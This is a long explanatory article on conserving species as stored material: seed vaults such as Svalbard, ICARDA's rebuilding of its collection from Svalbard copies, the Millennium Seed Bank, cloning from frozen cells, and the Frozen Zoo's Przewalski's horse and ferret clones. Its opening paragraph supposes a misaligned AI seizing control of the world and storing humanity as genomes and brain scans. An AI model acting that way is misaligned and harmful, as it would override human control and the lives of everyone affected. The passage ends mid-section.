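# Seed banks, frozen zoos and de-extinction as precedents for how a powerful AI might keep humanity

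## How a species can be kept without a living population

People have taken over the habitats of many species, and they keep some of those species as stored material: seeds in freezers, animal cells in liquid nitrogen, DNA sequences on computers. A collection of biological samples kept for later use is called a biobank. Conservationists build biobanks as insurance, hoping that somebody will one day turn the contents back into living organisms, but this seldom happens. Some writers on artificial intelligence have wondered whether a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could take control of the world and store humanity in the same way, as genomes and brain scans. Whether this could happen depends partly on the AI's motives and partly on biology. The biological questions are how much of a species a stored sample contains and how much somebody would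 have to add to get the species back.

### From a wild population to a sequence file

A living population is a group of live, breeding organisms of one species, in the wild or in human care. A species without one can still persist in several forms, listed below roughly from most to least complete.

| Form | What it keeps | What goes missing at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Wild population | Breeding organisms in their habitat | Nothing yet |
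| Captive population | Breeding organisms in human care | The habitat, skills that animals learn in it, some of their microbes, and usually part of the genetic variety |
| Seeds or frozen embryos | Whole young organisms, paused | Living adults to learn from and catch microbes from; for mammal embryos, the womb |
| Frozen living cells | A full genome in a working cell (half of one in sperm and eggs) | The embryo, and with it the egg needed to start one |
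| Dead tissue or DNA | The genome, often in pieces | The working cell |
| Sequence file | The order of the DNA letters | The molecule itself, and any stretch that nobody managed to read |

The order describes how much of each organism survives, but it is a poor guide to genetic variety. A zoo herd descended from a handful of founders can carry fewer gene variants than a freezer with cells from dozens of wild-caught animals, some of which never bred. Stored cells do not preserve learned behaviour or gut microbes. Many songbirds learn their songs from adults, so a bird hatched from stored cells after the last adult has died has none to copy. A mammal gets many of its gut bacteria from its mother, so one born to a surrogate of another species gets many of them from the surrogate.

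### Why many seeds survive drying and freezing

Seeds are the easiest living things to store, because a seed is a complete young plant packed with its own food, and most plants make seeds that tolerate drying. Botanists call these seeds *orthodox*. Berjak and Pammenter (2013), in *Implications of the lack of desiccation tolerance in recalcitrant seeds*, describe how an orthodox seed prepares to dry out. As it ripens, its cells pack insoluble protein into their vacuoles, the watery compartments that would otherwise collapse, while starch and fat add bulk. The cells stop copying and reading their DNA and shut down their metabolism. They also build up sugars and a family of small protective proteins, though exactly how these proteins work is still uncertain. Once the water content falls to about 0.3 grams per gram of dry matter, the cell contents set into a glass so viscous that damaging reactions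 become very slow. A seed this dry has no water left that could form ice, so a seed bank can store it at −18 °C.

The glass is not permanent, though, and stored seeds age. Berjak and Pammenter cite measurements on some 42,000 accessions from 276 species (an accession is one catalogued sample, usually many seeds from one population or variety). In short-lived species, viability fell by half in under 25 years; in the longest-lived, this took 80 to 500 years. Seeds from warm, dry regions tended to last longer than those from cool, wet ones. In one exceptional case, reported in *Seed longevity and genome damage*, date palm seeds about 2,000 years old from the site of Herod's palace near Jerusalem could still germinate.

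Other plants shed seeds that are wet and already active. These *recalcitrant* seeds move from development into germination without a pause. If they dry slowly, their active metabolism produces reactive oxygen molecules faster than the cells can clear them. If they freeze wet, ice crystals destroy their cells. Even with fast drying, the lowest water content they can survive is roughly ten times the lowest an orthodox seed can survive. The only long-term option is cryopreservation, which keeps cells or tissue alive but inactive at very low temperature, usually in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Most whole seeds are too big to dry and cool quickly enough, so technicians cut out the embryo and quickly dry and cool it instead. They have to work out the details for each species.

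About 8% of flowering plants have seeds that do not tolerate drying, according to *Integrative analysis of the late maturation programme and desiccation tolerance mechanisms*. Many of these plants grow in the tropics. Pence and Bruns (2022), in *The Tip of the Iceberg*, cite a projection that species with such seeds make up more than a quarter of all threatened plants. They also cite an analysis of plants that ordinary seed banks cannot keep, for this or other reasons, which found only 1% of the identified species in frozen collections. Research on freezing plants has largely followed economic value. When Pence and Bruns went through nearly 1,800 papers on plant cryopreservation, they found more than 20 each on papaya and coconut, and none on the dipterocarps, the tropical tree family with the most species on their list of hard-to-bank plants.

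### Cloning by nuclear transfer

Hardly any animals have an equivalent of the dry seed; tardigrades and some nematode worms are among the few. For larger animals, biobanks mostly freeze cells. The Frozen Zoo, run by the San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance, holds more than 11,500 cell lines, by the count in San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *Frozen Zoo*. A cell line consists of living cells grown from one animal's tissue, which a laboratory can freeze, thaw and grow again. Left to itself, a thawed line of skin cells makes more skin cells. Getting an animal out of it takes an egg, and the usual method is cloning by nuclear transfer, which *A Road Map for 21st Century Genetic Restoration* sets out in these steps:

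1. Technicians grow body cells from the animal they want to copy, often fibroblasts, a common type of connective-tissue cell.
2. They collect eggs from another female, living or recently dead, and remove the nucleus from each.
3. They fuse a body cell, or its nucleus, with the emptied egg, which then carries the donor's full set of chromosomes.
4. They grow the resulting embryo in a dish until it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells.
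5. They place it in the womb of a surrogate mother, who carries it to birth.

The clone is not quite an exact copy, because mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, and the clone gets most or all of its mitochondria from the egg. Cloning is also wasteful, because laboratories use many eggs for each viable embryo and many embryos die before birth.

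Because of that waste, cloning a rare animal depends on a common one. Nobody can take large numbers of eggs from the last few females of a species, and an extinct species has no females. Eggs and surrogates therefore have to come from a close relative, preferably a domestic one whose reproduction breeders already understand. *The Complexities of Interspecies Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* lists successes between close relatives: grey wolves with dogs, African wildcats with domestic cats, gaur (a wild ox) with cattle, and Bactrian camels with dromedaries. Between more distant species, the embryo often stops developing because the egg fails to switch on the foreign genes, or because the nucleus and the mitochondria do not work together. Relatedness does not guarantee success, and *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species* (Bao, Tay and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a mitochondrial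 mismatch even within the pig family.

An embryo that gets through all this can still fail in the womb. The surrogate's immune system may reject it, the placenta may not work, or the two species' pregnancies may differ too much in length. An artificial womb would remove the need for a surrogate, but Turner, Keyte and colleagues (2025), in their review *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation*, found none that had carried a mammal to term. The best results they cite are a fetal lamb kept alive for four weeks and mouse embryos supported from day 5 to day 11. Most of the reviewers work for Colossal Biosciences, a company that pursues de-extinction (attempts to produce living members of an extinct species, or close imitations), so they have little reason to understate what the technology can do.

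### Why birds need a different method

Nuclear transfer needs an egg cell at the right early stage, and in a bird that cell sits high in the hen's reproductive tract, where it is hard to reach without killing her. The cell's size also makes its nucleus very hard to find, let alone remove. Turner and colleagues put the diameter of a chicken's egg cell at about 10,000 times that of its nucleus.

Bird researchers use germ cells instead. A young bird embryo has a few hundred primordial germ cells, the precursors of eggs and sperm, which researchers can collect from its blood. In *Interspecific Germline Transmission of Cultured Primordial Germ Cells*, van de Lavoir, Collarini and colleagues (2012) describe multiplying the roughly 200 such cells from a single chicken embryo a millionfold and injecting some into guinea fowl embryos. The male guinea fowl grew up to produce chicken sperm, and hens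 inseminated with it had normal chicks.

Germ cells from most birds die or change in culture, and for years only the chicken's could be grown long term. Doddamani, Lázár and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation of goose primordial germ cells in vitro*, added the domestic goose, after initial attempts with quail, guinea fowl, duck and turkey had failed. In some bird species the germ cells also carry an extra chromosome that the rest of the body lacks, and they argue that body cells from those species could never form working eggs or sperm. Frozen skin cells may therefore not be enough to restore such a species, however good the technique becomes.

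### Eggs and sperm from body cells

Cloning copies one animal at a time, but a species needs sex to shuffle the genes of two parents into new combinations. Researchers are therefore interested in making eggs and sperm from frozen body cells. Biologists can already turn a skin or blood cell into an induced pluripotent stem cell, which can become any cell type, by switching on a few genes. In principle, they can then steer the stem cell into a primordial germ cell, mature that into an egg or sperm, use it to create an embryo, and transfer the embryo to a surrogate. This would let animals that died without offspring become parents.

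According to *From Somatic Cells to Offspring* (Khan, Rungsiwiwut and colleagues, 2026), the mouse is the only mammal in which researchers have turned stem cells into working eggs or sperm and then produced young from them. Even in mice, only a small fraction of the starting cells survive the process.

Research on making human eggs and sperm from other cells is moving fast. The fertility company Conception, in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), announced immature egg cells grown from reprogrammed blood cells. Two months later, Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026) reported early-stage human sperm cells made from skin or blood. Neither can yet be used for fertilisation, partly because germ cells mature only with the support of ovary or testis tissue, and for most species nobody knows how to build that tissue in a dish. Bao and colleagues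 found no live birth by any route from the reprogrammed cells of a wild species.

### What gene editing adds

Most extinct species left no living cells, only bones, skins and the broken DNA inside them. Researchers can read the fragments and assemble a sequence, but they cannot grow an organism from the sequence alone. As Bao and colleagues put it, "Ancient DNA provides a parts list, not a working cell." Biologists have built working genomes for bacteria and whole chromosomes for yeast from synthetic DNA, but in each case they had a living cell to put them in.

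Gene editing is a way around this. Researchers compare the extinct genome with that of a living relative and change the relative's cells at selected points. Stem cells suit this work because they keep multiplying through many rounds of edits. According to KSL's *US company announces progress toward resurrecting the extinct dodo*, in October 2026 Colossal had a dodo genome that was 95% complete, and its software had narrowed hundreds of thousands of genetic differences to about 2,300 candidates linked to beak size and shape. Those candidates still need testing, and they cover only one feature of the bird. Colossal would make the chosen edits in cells of the Nicobar pigeon.

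Such work produces a proxy, a living organism altered to resemble an extinct species without having its full genome. Researchers disagree about whether to call that de-extinction. Turner and colleagues treat de-extinction as a continuum and accept an animal that can fill the lost ecological role. Bao and colleagues hold that the answer depends on the starting material. They consider an edited pigeon still a pigeon and say that only intact cells frozen before extinction could bring back the species itself. The broader definition may be good enough for a forest that has lost the bird that spread its seeds, but it does not help decide whether anyone has kept the dodo.

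### Thawed, born, restored

People reporting a revival, which means turning stored material back into living organisms, often confuse three very different results. The first is a thawed sample that proves to be alive, such as a seed that sprouts or a cell line that starts dividing. The second is the birth of an individual. The third is the return of a self-sustaining population, which breeds without further material from the freezer. Specialists also confuse them. Turner and colleagues give the bucardo, a Pyrenean wild goat, two extinction dates: 2000, when the last one died, and 2003, when a single clone was born and survived only briefly. The second date mistakenly treats the birth of one animal as the return of a population.

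Building a population after a first birth takes things that no biobank holds. The founders must include both sexes and enough genetic variety, and clones of one animal provide neither. They also need somewhere to live that is free of whatever killed off their predecessors. For the northern white rhino, of which only two females remain, Bao and colleagues regard the need for secure land in Central Africa as the main constraint, ahead of any laboratory problem.

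Plants with orthodox seeds are much easier to restore. One accession can hold hundreds of genetically different embryos, none of which needs a surrogate. A gardener with soil and water can raise a breeding population from them in a few seasons, or a few decades for a slow-maturing tree. The population still needs its habitat to live in the wild again.

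## Seed banks for crops and wild plants

Dry seeds should be the stored material most likely to grow back into living populations. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, holds backup copies of the world's crop collections, and one large collection has already been withdrawn and grown to produce new seed. The Millennium Seed Bank, in southern England, stores the seeds of wild plants, for which there are far fewer recorded cases of regrowth into living populations.

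### Who owns the seeds in Svalbard

The vault grew out of a cheap local seed store. In 1984 the Nordic Gene Bank put a steel container in an abandoned coal mine on Svalbard, where frozen ground kept the seeds at −3 to −4 °C without machinery and with little supervision. The container eventually held about 13,000 samples. Other genebanks (biobanks for crops and farm animals) took an interest, and in 2004 Norway offered to build an international version. According to *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, 19 genebanks sent 237,106 samples for the opening on 26 February 2008.

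The new chambers lie under 40 to 60 metres of rock. Permafrost alone would keep them at −3 to −5 °C, and refrigeration cools them to −18 °C, so in a power cut the seeds would stay frozen but become warmer than they should be. In October 2016 heavy rain sent more water into the entrance tunnel than ever before. None of it reached the seeds, but Norway paid for a new watertight tunnel, which was ready in 2019.

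Norway owns the vault, and its agriculture ministry is responsible overall for management, security and funding (Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food, *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone*, 2026). NordGen, the Nordic countries' shared genebank, handles the seeds and keeps the public database. The third partner is the Crop Trust, an international organisation that finances genebanks from an endowment. Nobody works in the vault from day to day, and NordGen opens it for deposits in about three weeks of the year.

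Norway owns the Svalbard seed vault. Each genebank keeps ownership of the seeds it deposits there, and only that genebank may withdraw them or open the boxes, according to NordGen's *The Seed Vault opened for its 70th seed deposit*. Airport staff X-ray the sealed boxes on arrival, and nobody looks inside after that. A plant breeder who wants a particular barley has to ask the genebank that deposited it, not the vault. Genebanks must make their material available for research and breeding as a condition of using the vault.

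Before sending seeds to Svalbard, a genebank must have them in its own long-term store and, under the deposit rules, a backup in a second genebank elsewhere, so the Svalbard sample is a third copy. The guidelines ask for at least 500 living seeds of a genetically varied accession and 300 of a uniform one. The depositor normally checks whether the Svalbard seeds are still alive by testing seeds from the same harvest at its own genebank. If too few germinate, it must grow a new batch and send fresh seed to Svalbard.

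Storage is free, but many genebanks cannot afford to grow, dry, pack and ship the seed. NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* counts 38 new depositors from 2023 to 2025 and attributes the increase mainly to projects that paid for this work.

By the end of 2025 the vault held 1,378,238 samples of 6,521 species from 131 genebanks. That is an average of more than 200 samples per species, but the spread is very uneven. At the end of 2024, wheat, rice, barley and other members of their genera made up 43% of the samples. The vault therefore mostly stores variety within a few crops. Its holdings reached 1,401,285 samples in June 2026. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reported that 21 genebanks added more than 16,000 in October, which brings the total to roughly 1,417,000 if nobody has withdrawn any since June.

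### From Aleppo to Svalbard and back

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept its genebank at Tel Hadia, just outside Aleppo in Syria. It held barley, wheat, lentils, chickpeas, faba beans and many of their wild relatives from the region where farming began. Some of the traditional varieties had probably disappeared from farmers' fields. ICARDA was among the first genebanks to send duplicates to Svalbard in 2008, and had more than 100,000 samples there when war broke out in 2011.

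Most of the staff left in 2012. A few Syrian employees stayed and packed another 14,363 samples, which they got out in three shipments between 2012 and 2014. NordGen opened the vault specially to receive them. By the last shipment, 83% of the collection had a copy in Svalbard, according to Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020). The staff had also sent a further 13,939 accessions to the national genebank in Turkey.

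The cold store in Aleppo was still intact in 2015, after the staff had left, and ICARDA describes the 141,000 accessions there as safely stored at that point. Most of the seeds were presumably still alive, but the collection was no longer useful because nobody could grow fresh seed from it or send any to breeders. ICARDA decided to rebuild in Lebanon and Morocco from the Svalbard copies. It lost all access to the Aleppo site, Tel Hadia, that September, and armed groups later occupied it. In March 2026 the head of ICARDA's genetic resources team described the original collection as lost, according to a Syrian state news agency report carried by the Italian trade agency ITA (2026). The report also described looting and extensive destruction at the site.

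ICARDA withdrew its samples from Svalbard in three batches. The figures below come from a table ICARDA published, and each country's total is the sum of the table's entries for individual crops.

| Year | Samples to Lebanon | Samples to Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All three | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

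NordGen's own records give a total eight samples higher. Morocco received nearly all of the cultivated wheat and barley and most of the chickpeas and lentils. Lebanon received the faba beans, most of the forage plants and most of the wild relatives.

A packet of a few hundred seeds preserves a variety but is far too small to share, so ICARDA had to multiply every accession. Its staff sowed the first batch in November 2015 and harvested new seed from the annual cereals and legumes in 2016, about a year after the seed came out of storage. In February and September 2017 they returned fresh seed of more than 20,000 accessions to the vault, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*.

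Wheat and barley were easier to regrow because they mostly pollinate themselves, so thousands of accessions can grow side by side in open plots and still breed true. Faba beans and many wild forage plants cross freely, and seed from a mixed plot would no longer represent any of the original accessions. ICARDA grows these plants in mesh isolation cages in Lebanon, of which there were 240 by 2020, and puts bumblebees into the 200 that hold plants unable to fertilise themselves. The harvest then has to be dried, cleaned, counted, tested and sealed, and a mistake at any step may not show until somebody opens the packet years later.

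According to the Crop Trust, ICARDA has regenerated more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* (2019) reported that the seeds from the 2015 and 2017 withdrawals all germinated well. None of those seeds had spent more than about nine years in the vault, so the result shows that the packing and the cold store work, but it provides little evidence about seeds stored for a century. NordGen is studying those in a separate 100-year germination experiment.

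The number of accessions back in Svalbard rose to 71,229 by October 2019. It reached 100,931 after a delivery in February 2022, according to *Svalbard 'doomsday' vault receives additional ICARDA seed samples* by CGIAR, the network of research centres to which ICARDA belongs. That is 87% of the number withdrawn, but the two sets differ because ICARDA has also deposited seed that did not come from the Svalbard copies. Smaller deliveries have followed, including 1,172 samples in June 2026.

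The collection lost 1,657 of its 141,052 accessions in the war, or 1.2%, by the Crop Trust's count. None of these had a copy anywhere else. The rebuilding was expected to last until at least 2030, with money from national institutes, CGIAR's donors, the Crop Trust and the European Commission, among others. Duplicates stored in a mountain saved the seeds, but turning them back into a working collection took two host countries, field stations, trained staff and more than a decade of funding.

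### Why so few samples have come out

Genebanks had deposited 1,494,785 samples in Svalbard by the end of 2025, and ICARDA's withdrawals equal 7.8% of that number. One depositor out of 131, ICARDA, lost the use of its genebank and took back everything it had sent, so the percentage does not show what share of the stored samples people found useful.

Apart from ICARDA, depositors have withdrawn only ten samples out of more than a million, so *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* is very nearly right to call ICARDA's case the first and only withdrawal. According to NordGen's yearly figures, NordGen itself took out three samples of barley in 2014 and the Swiss institute Agroscope took out seven of rye in 2019, in both cases to grow fresh seed. The other removals in the table are corrections to the records and one badly sealed packet.

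Rare withdrawals are a good result for a vault that holds third copies. Breeders and researchers get their seed from the home genebanks, and ICARDA alone sends out more than 10,000 samples a year. A genebank has reason to turn to Svalbard only after something has gone wrong at home, so heavy use of the vault would mean that genebanks were failing. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* compares the vault to an insurance policy and expresses the hope that there will be no further withdrawals. The vault is therefore a poor example of humanity locking up living things and forgetting them, because most of what it holds has living relatives in fields and working copies in other freezers.

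The argument holds only while the other copies exist. If a home genebank lets its seeds die and nobody notices, the Svalbard sample becomes the last one, and the lack of withdrawals is no longer reassuring. Many genebanks are short of money, and some are probably losing accessions in their own cold stores. War also remains a danger. Sudan's national genebank, which has been rebuilding its collection during a civil war, managed to deposit 982 samples in June 2026, and Ukraine sent 773 that October.

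The number of boxes leaving the vault will probably rise in any case, because the oldest deposits are ageing. NordGen wants more attention and money for replacing them. Once a genebank has sent new seed for every accession in an old box, the old box is removed. Future reports on withdrawals will have to distinguish this routine replacement from rescues like ICARDA's.

### The Millennium Seed Bank

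The Royal Botanic Gardens, Kew, opened the Millennium Seed Bank at Wakehurst in Sussex in 2000. By 2025 it held about 2.5 billion seeds from some 40,000 species, nearly all of them wild. That is about six times as many species as Svalbard has. Svalbard keeps hundreds of thousands of variants of a few crops so that breeders can go on improving them, while Kew and its partner institutions around the world try to collect at least some seed from as many wild species as possible.

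Kew's staff also handle the seeds, which nobody at Svalbard may do. They clean each new collection and X-ray or cut open a sample to look for empty and insect-damaged seeds. Then they dry the collection and freeze it at about −20 °C. To test viability, they sow a small sample on agar in a dish and count how many seeds germinate, and they repeat this test about every ten years. They cut open the seeds that don't germinate, because firm, fresh ones may be dormant, while soft or mouldy ones are dead.

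Dormancy makes wild seeds harder to test than wheat. Breeders have selected crops for thousands of years to sprout promptly when sown. A wild seed may need a cold winter, a warm spell followed by a cold one, or smoke from a fire before it sprouts, and for a little-known species somebody has to work out which. Until then, a bank can hold living seeds that its staff do not know how to germinate. Each test also uses up seeds, which matters when a rare plant has yielded only a few dozen.

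Some threatened plants cannot be stored in a seed bank's freezer because their seeds die when dried. Wyse, Dickie and Willis (2018), in *Seed banking not an option for many threatened plants*, estimated that this applies to 36% of critically endangered species and a third of all tree species, including oaks. Until somebody works out how to freeze their embryos, these species depend on living plants in botanic gardens.

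Even for plants whose seeds store well, restoring a meadow from a seed bank usually means growing much more seed than the bank holds. Kew's holdings average about 60,000 seeds per species. If a grassland restoration project sowed one species at ten seeds per square metre, as part of a mixture, the average holding would cover only about 0.6 hectares, even if the bank gave away every seed. Like ICARDA, a restoration project therefore needs land, growers and a season or more to multiply the seed before the main sowing. Kew set up its UK Native Seed Hub in 2011 partly to multiply seed of British wild flowers and grasses.

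Wild-seed banks also keep seeds for reasons other than restoration. A seed specialist told the magazine Geographical that at least half of the material in the Millennium Seed Bank is formally classed as economically important, and that researchers can use it for a vast range of studies. The number of samples a wild-seed bank sends out is a poor measure of how much it restores, because a sample may well go to a laboratory instead of being planted in a field.

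The plant strategy that governments adopted under the Convention on Biological Diversity for the decade to 2020 called for 75% of threatened plants to be in collections outside their habitats, and for at least 20% to be available for recovery and restoration programmes. Plants could count as available without being planted, but the target gave countries something to report against. The strategy adopted in December 2022 dropped the numerical targets for such collections. The specialist interviewed by Geographical regretted this and thought the storage goal was feasible with enough investment.

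### Plants that came back from seed

Interrupted brome, a grass known only from England, was returned to the wild from stored seed. It grew as a weed among fodder crops such as clover and sainfoin, and declined as farmers changed their crops and cleaned their seed better. Botanists last saw it growing wild in 1972, in Cambridgeshire. It survived because one of them, Philip Smith, had collected seed in the 1960s and kept growing it. Conservationists used that stock to reintroduce the grass at a nature reserve at Aston Rowant in Oxfordshire in 2004.

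The reintroduction of interrupted brome produced a breeding population, but one that depends on people. The grass is an annual that needs bare, disturbed soil, and its seeds do not last long in the ground. Ploughing for crops used to provide that soil. Now a reserve manager has to dig the ground, and if the digging stops for a few years, the grass will probably vanish again. Smith had kept a small living population in cultivation, so although the grass came close to extinction, it was never reduced to stored seed alone.

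The last wild plant of *Cylindrocline lorencei*, a daisy relative from Mauritius, was gone by about 1990, and the seeds held at the botanical conservatory in Brest, France, would no longer germinate. Staff there found small patches of living cells in some of the embryos and grew whole plants from them in culture, bringing back a species that had no living plants left. But the plants came from very few embryos, so a population grown from them would have little genetic diversity, and Mauritius has lost most of its native forest to farming and introduced species.

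The Judean date palm is much more famous but a weaker example. The 2,000-year-old seeds came from the fortress of Masada and had been in storage for four decades when Elaine Solowey, an Israeli horticulturist working with the physician Sarah Sallon, planted three of them in 2005. One grew into a male tree named Methuselah. Solowey and Sallon later planted 32 more ancient seeds from Masada and other desert sites, and six grew. One of these, a female named Hannah, was pollinated with Methuselah's pollen and bore about a hundred dates in 2020.

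Date palms were never in danger as a species, since farmers grow them by the million, but the group of varieties for which ancient Judea was known had disappeared. Seven trees of both sexes can produce seedlings, and growers can copy a good palm from its offshoots, so a grove is feasible. In 2020, though, the result was a handful of trees and a first crop of fruit.

Like ICARDA's barley, these plants had to get through germination or cell culture, but their needs afterwards were different. Breeders were waiting for the barley, and donors paid for the work. A wheat or barley accession needs only a prepared plot and a farmer or technician to look after it. A crop's habitat is a field, which people can make when they need one. One botanist looked after interrupted brome for decades, and it then needed someone to recreate a kind of farmland that farmers had given up. On Mauritius, conservationists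 would have to clear invasive plants and keep them out for as long as the species was to survive there.

### Seeds on herbarium sheets

Some plants died out before anyone thought of freezing their seeds, but dried specimens of them remain in herbaria, the collections of pressed plants that botanists use to name and compare species. A few of these specimens were collected in fruit. In *Selecting the best candidates for resurrecting extinct-in-the-wild plants from herbaria*, Albani Rocchetti and colleagues (2022) listed 361 extinct seed plants and found herbarium specimens with seeds for 161 of them, 556 specimens in all.

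They then ranked the candidates by a score that combined whether the species or its relatives have seeds that tolerate drying, how long such seeds usually live, and how old the specimen is. A recent specimen of a plant with long-lived seeds that tolerate drying ranks near the top. They also looked at where each species sits on the evolutionary tree, so that botanists could give priority to plants with no close living relatives.

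The score ranks which seeds to try first, but it doesn't measure whether any are alive, and there is no reliable way to find out without trying to grow them. Herbaria were not designed to keep seeds alive. Collectors often dried plants with heat, many institutions treated the sheets with poisons to keep insects away, and the specimens have spent decades at room temperature, where seeds age far faster than in a freezer. Each attempt also destroys part of a specimen that may be one of three or four in the world, so curators have good reason to refuse.

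When the ranking appeared, nobody had brought back a globally extinct plant this way, and Albani Rocchetti and colleagues hoped it would lead to the first. Cell culture of the kind used in Brest might rescue an embryo too weak to sprout. A single success would give one plant or a few siblings. Many plants cannot fertilise themselves, so a lone survivor of such a species could not produce seed unless a second sheet, from a different plant, also held a living seed.

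## The Frozen Zoo in San Diego and the animals cloned from it

Kurt Benirschke began freezing animal cells at the San Diego Zoo in 1975, about two decades before anyone could make an animal from the kind of cell he stored. He had no particular use in mind. According to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *The Frozen Zoo* (2025), he often said, "You must collect things for reasons you don't yet understand."

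By 1984 he had two possible uses in mind, writing that the cell lines were for a time when people would want to reconstruct pedigrees, or when animals of that kind would no longer be available. Novak, Brand and colleagues (2025), who quote the remark in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning*, point out that he was far ahead of the technology. Biologists could then produce young only from germ cells and the cells of embryos and fetuses, but zoos were mostly freezing cells from adult bodies. In 1996 the birth of Dolly the sheep, a clone of an adult ewe, showed that adult cells could also be used for cloning.

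### What the freezers hold

The Frozen Zoo's staff grow each cell line from a piece of skin or other tissue, taken from an animal that has died or from a live one during a routine veterinary examination. Cells from each kind of animal need their own growing conditions, and for roughly the first two decades the staff could bank only mammals. They added their first birds and reptiles between 1993 and 2003, and their first amphibians and fish after that.

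San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance (2025) counted about 11,500 cell lines in the Frozen Zoo in May 2025. They came from 1,337 species, and from almost twice as many animals as live in the Alliance's two parks. The collection also includes over 2,300 eggs and sperm samples. It grows by about 245 animals a year, some 40 of them from species new to the collection, according to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance (2023). At that rate it should now hold close to 12,000 cell lines. Turner and colleagues add that duplicates are stored at several other sites, so a fire in San Diego would not destroy everything.

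Scientists use the cells far more often for research than for cloning. They have examined chromosomes, sequenced dozens of reference genomes, and studied which species might be susceptible to COVID-19. The zoo shares samples and data with hundreds of collaborators, but releases cells only on a limited basis, for non-commercial projects it considers valuable to conservation.

### Eight births from four species

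Scientists have produced live clones of four species from the Frozen Zoo's cells. The table draws mainly on a list of cloned endangered species in *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* (Novak, Ryder and colleagues, 2025).

| Species | Clones born | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gaur, a wild ox | One in 2001 | Died two days after birth |
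| Banteng, another wild ox | Two in 2003 | One survived infancy, but was infertile because his testicles had not descended |
| Przewalski's horse | One in 2020, one in 2023 | Both healthy in early 2025, and still too young to breed |
| Black-footed ferret | One in 2020, two in 2023 | All three grew up and two had young; two of the three have since died |

A different research group cloned another gaur in 2012, but it also died soon after birth. The cells used to clone the banteng had been frozen for 25 years, the ferret's for 32 and the first horse's for 40, so the cells were still usable after decades in storage.

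Four of the 1,337 species have been cloned, or about 0.3%. The zoo's larger totals include subspecies, so the share of full species is probably a little higher. Most of the other species have not needed cloning because they still have living populations, and breeding those costs less than cloning. Cloning is worthwhile mainly when the frozen cells carry genes that the living animals have lost or are about to lose.

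Many of the banked species also cannot be cloned yet. Nuclear transfer does not work in birds, and nobody has raised a healthy adult amphibian from the body cells of another adult. Researchers have cloned only mammals for conservation. The percentage also leaves out revivals from frozen sperm. In 2023, scientists fertilised sunflower sea star eggs with thawed sperm and got dozens of young, according to Axios' *How San Diego's Frozen Zoo is saving endangered species*.

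Even so, scientists have tried to clone very few of the banked mammals. To find out why conservation cloning had stayed so small, Novak and colleagues compiled a history of every species cloned by nuclear transfer and wrote to the scientists behind the conservation projects. Most of those projects had stopped after a first pregnancy or birth. The scientists mainly blamed a lack of money and other resources, along with regulation and a lack of political support. None of them gave biological difficulty as the main reason.

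The reviewers' own figures suggest that biology matters more than that. Conservation projects had produced 72 live births, and only 38 of those clones lived to weaning. Attempts on another 14 kinds of animal produced no live young. Researchers transferred 1,600 sand cat embryos and got 14 births, but none of the kittens survived to weaning. When so few embryos survive, a project needs a lot of money to produce one healthy animal, so a shortage of funds is partly a biological problem. Money can reduce these losses, though. After years of well-funded experiments, laboratories raised the success rate from 7% to about 24% in cattle, and from 1–3% to a similar level in mice. Several of the reviewers work for the organisations that cloned the horses and ferrets, so they have an interest in presenting lack of funding as the main obstacle to cloning.

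### A stallion that breeders had passed over

Przewalski's horse, the wild horse of Central Asia, is the clearest example of what a clone can add to a population that is already breeding. It died out in the wild in the 1960s and later returned through zoo breeding, but all living Przewalski's horses descend from 12 wild animals captured between 1898 and 1947.

Kuporovitch, a zoo stallion who lived from 1975 to 1998, had some domestic horse ancestry. Breeders were trying to remove such ancestry, a policy they did not fully abandon until 2004, so they bred from him in only 4 of his 21 possible seasons. His descendants made up 61 of the 8,316 horses born in the breeding programme from 1978 to 2023. But he also carried an unusually large share of the genes of two of the 12 wild founders, and those genes were becoming rare.

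Zoos measure this with kinship, the probability that two copies of a gene, one taken at random from each of two animals, come from the same ancestor. It is 0.25 for full siblings with unrelated parents and 0.125 for half-siblings. The average across all pairs in a herd is the mean kinship, and one minus that average estimates the share of the founders' gene diversity that the herd still has. In 2020 the managed North American herd of 121 horses had a mean kinship of 0.2175, so two horses picked at random were, on average, almost as closely related as full siblings. Kuporovitch's average kinship with that herd was 0.093. The figure for his sister's cells was slightly lower, but a stallion can father many more foals than a mare can bear.

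Adding one such animal would raise the herd's retained gene diversity only slightly, from 78.3% to 78.5% by a rough calculation from these figures. The larger benefit comes through the animal's foals, and it shrinks as they accumulate. When Novak and colleagues modelled eight foals from the first clone, his line's kinship with the herd, recalculated for a later year, rose from 0.114 to 0.141, still well below the herd's average of 0.205.

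The cloning went unusually well. ViaGen, a company that clones pets and horses for customers, put 11 embryos into 11 domestic mares. Seven became pregnant and two gave birth, to Kurt in August 2020 and to Ollie in February 2023. The partners used Kuporovitch's cells both times, partly in case Kurt died before breeding. They expected Kurt to mature in late 2025 and Ollie in 2028. The Frozen Zoo has cell lines from 298 Przewalski's horses, so breeders could choose other donors once Kuporovitch's genes are common again.

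### Willa and the seven founders

Black-footed ferrets live on the North American prairie and eat mainly prairie dogs. They once numbered in the hundreds of thousands, but farmers and governments poisoned most of the prairie dogs, and plague and canine distemper killed many of the remaining ferrets. Biologists presumed the species extinct in 1979, but two years later a ranch dog led people to a surviving population near Meeteetse, Wyoming. In 1986, biologists took the last 18 into captivity (Hindustan Times, *In 1986, biologists captured the last 18 black-footed ferrets*, 2026).

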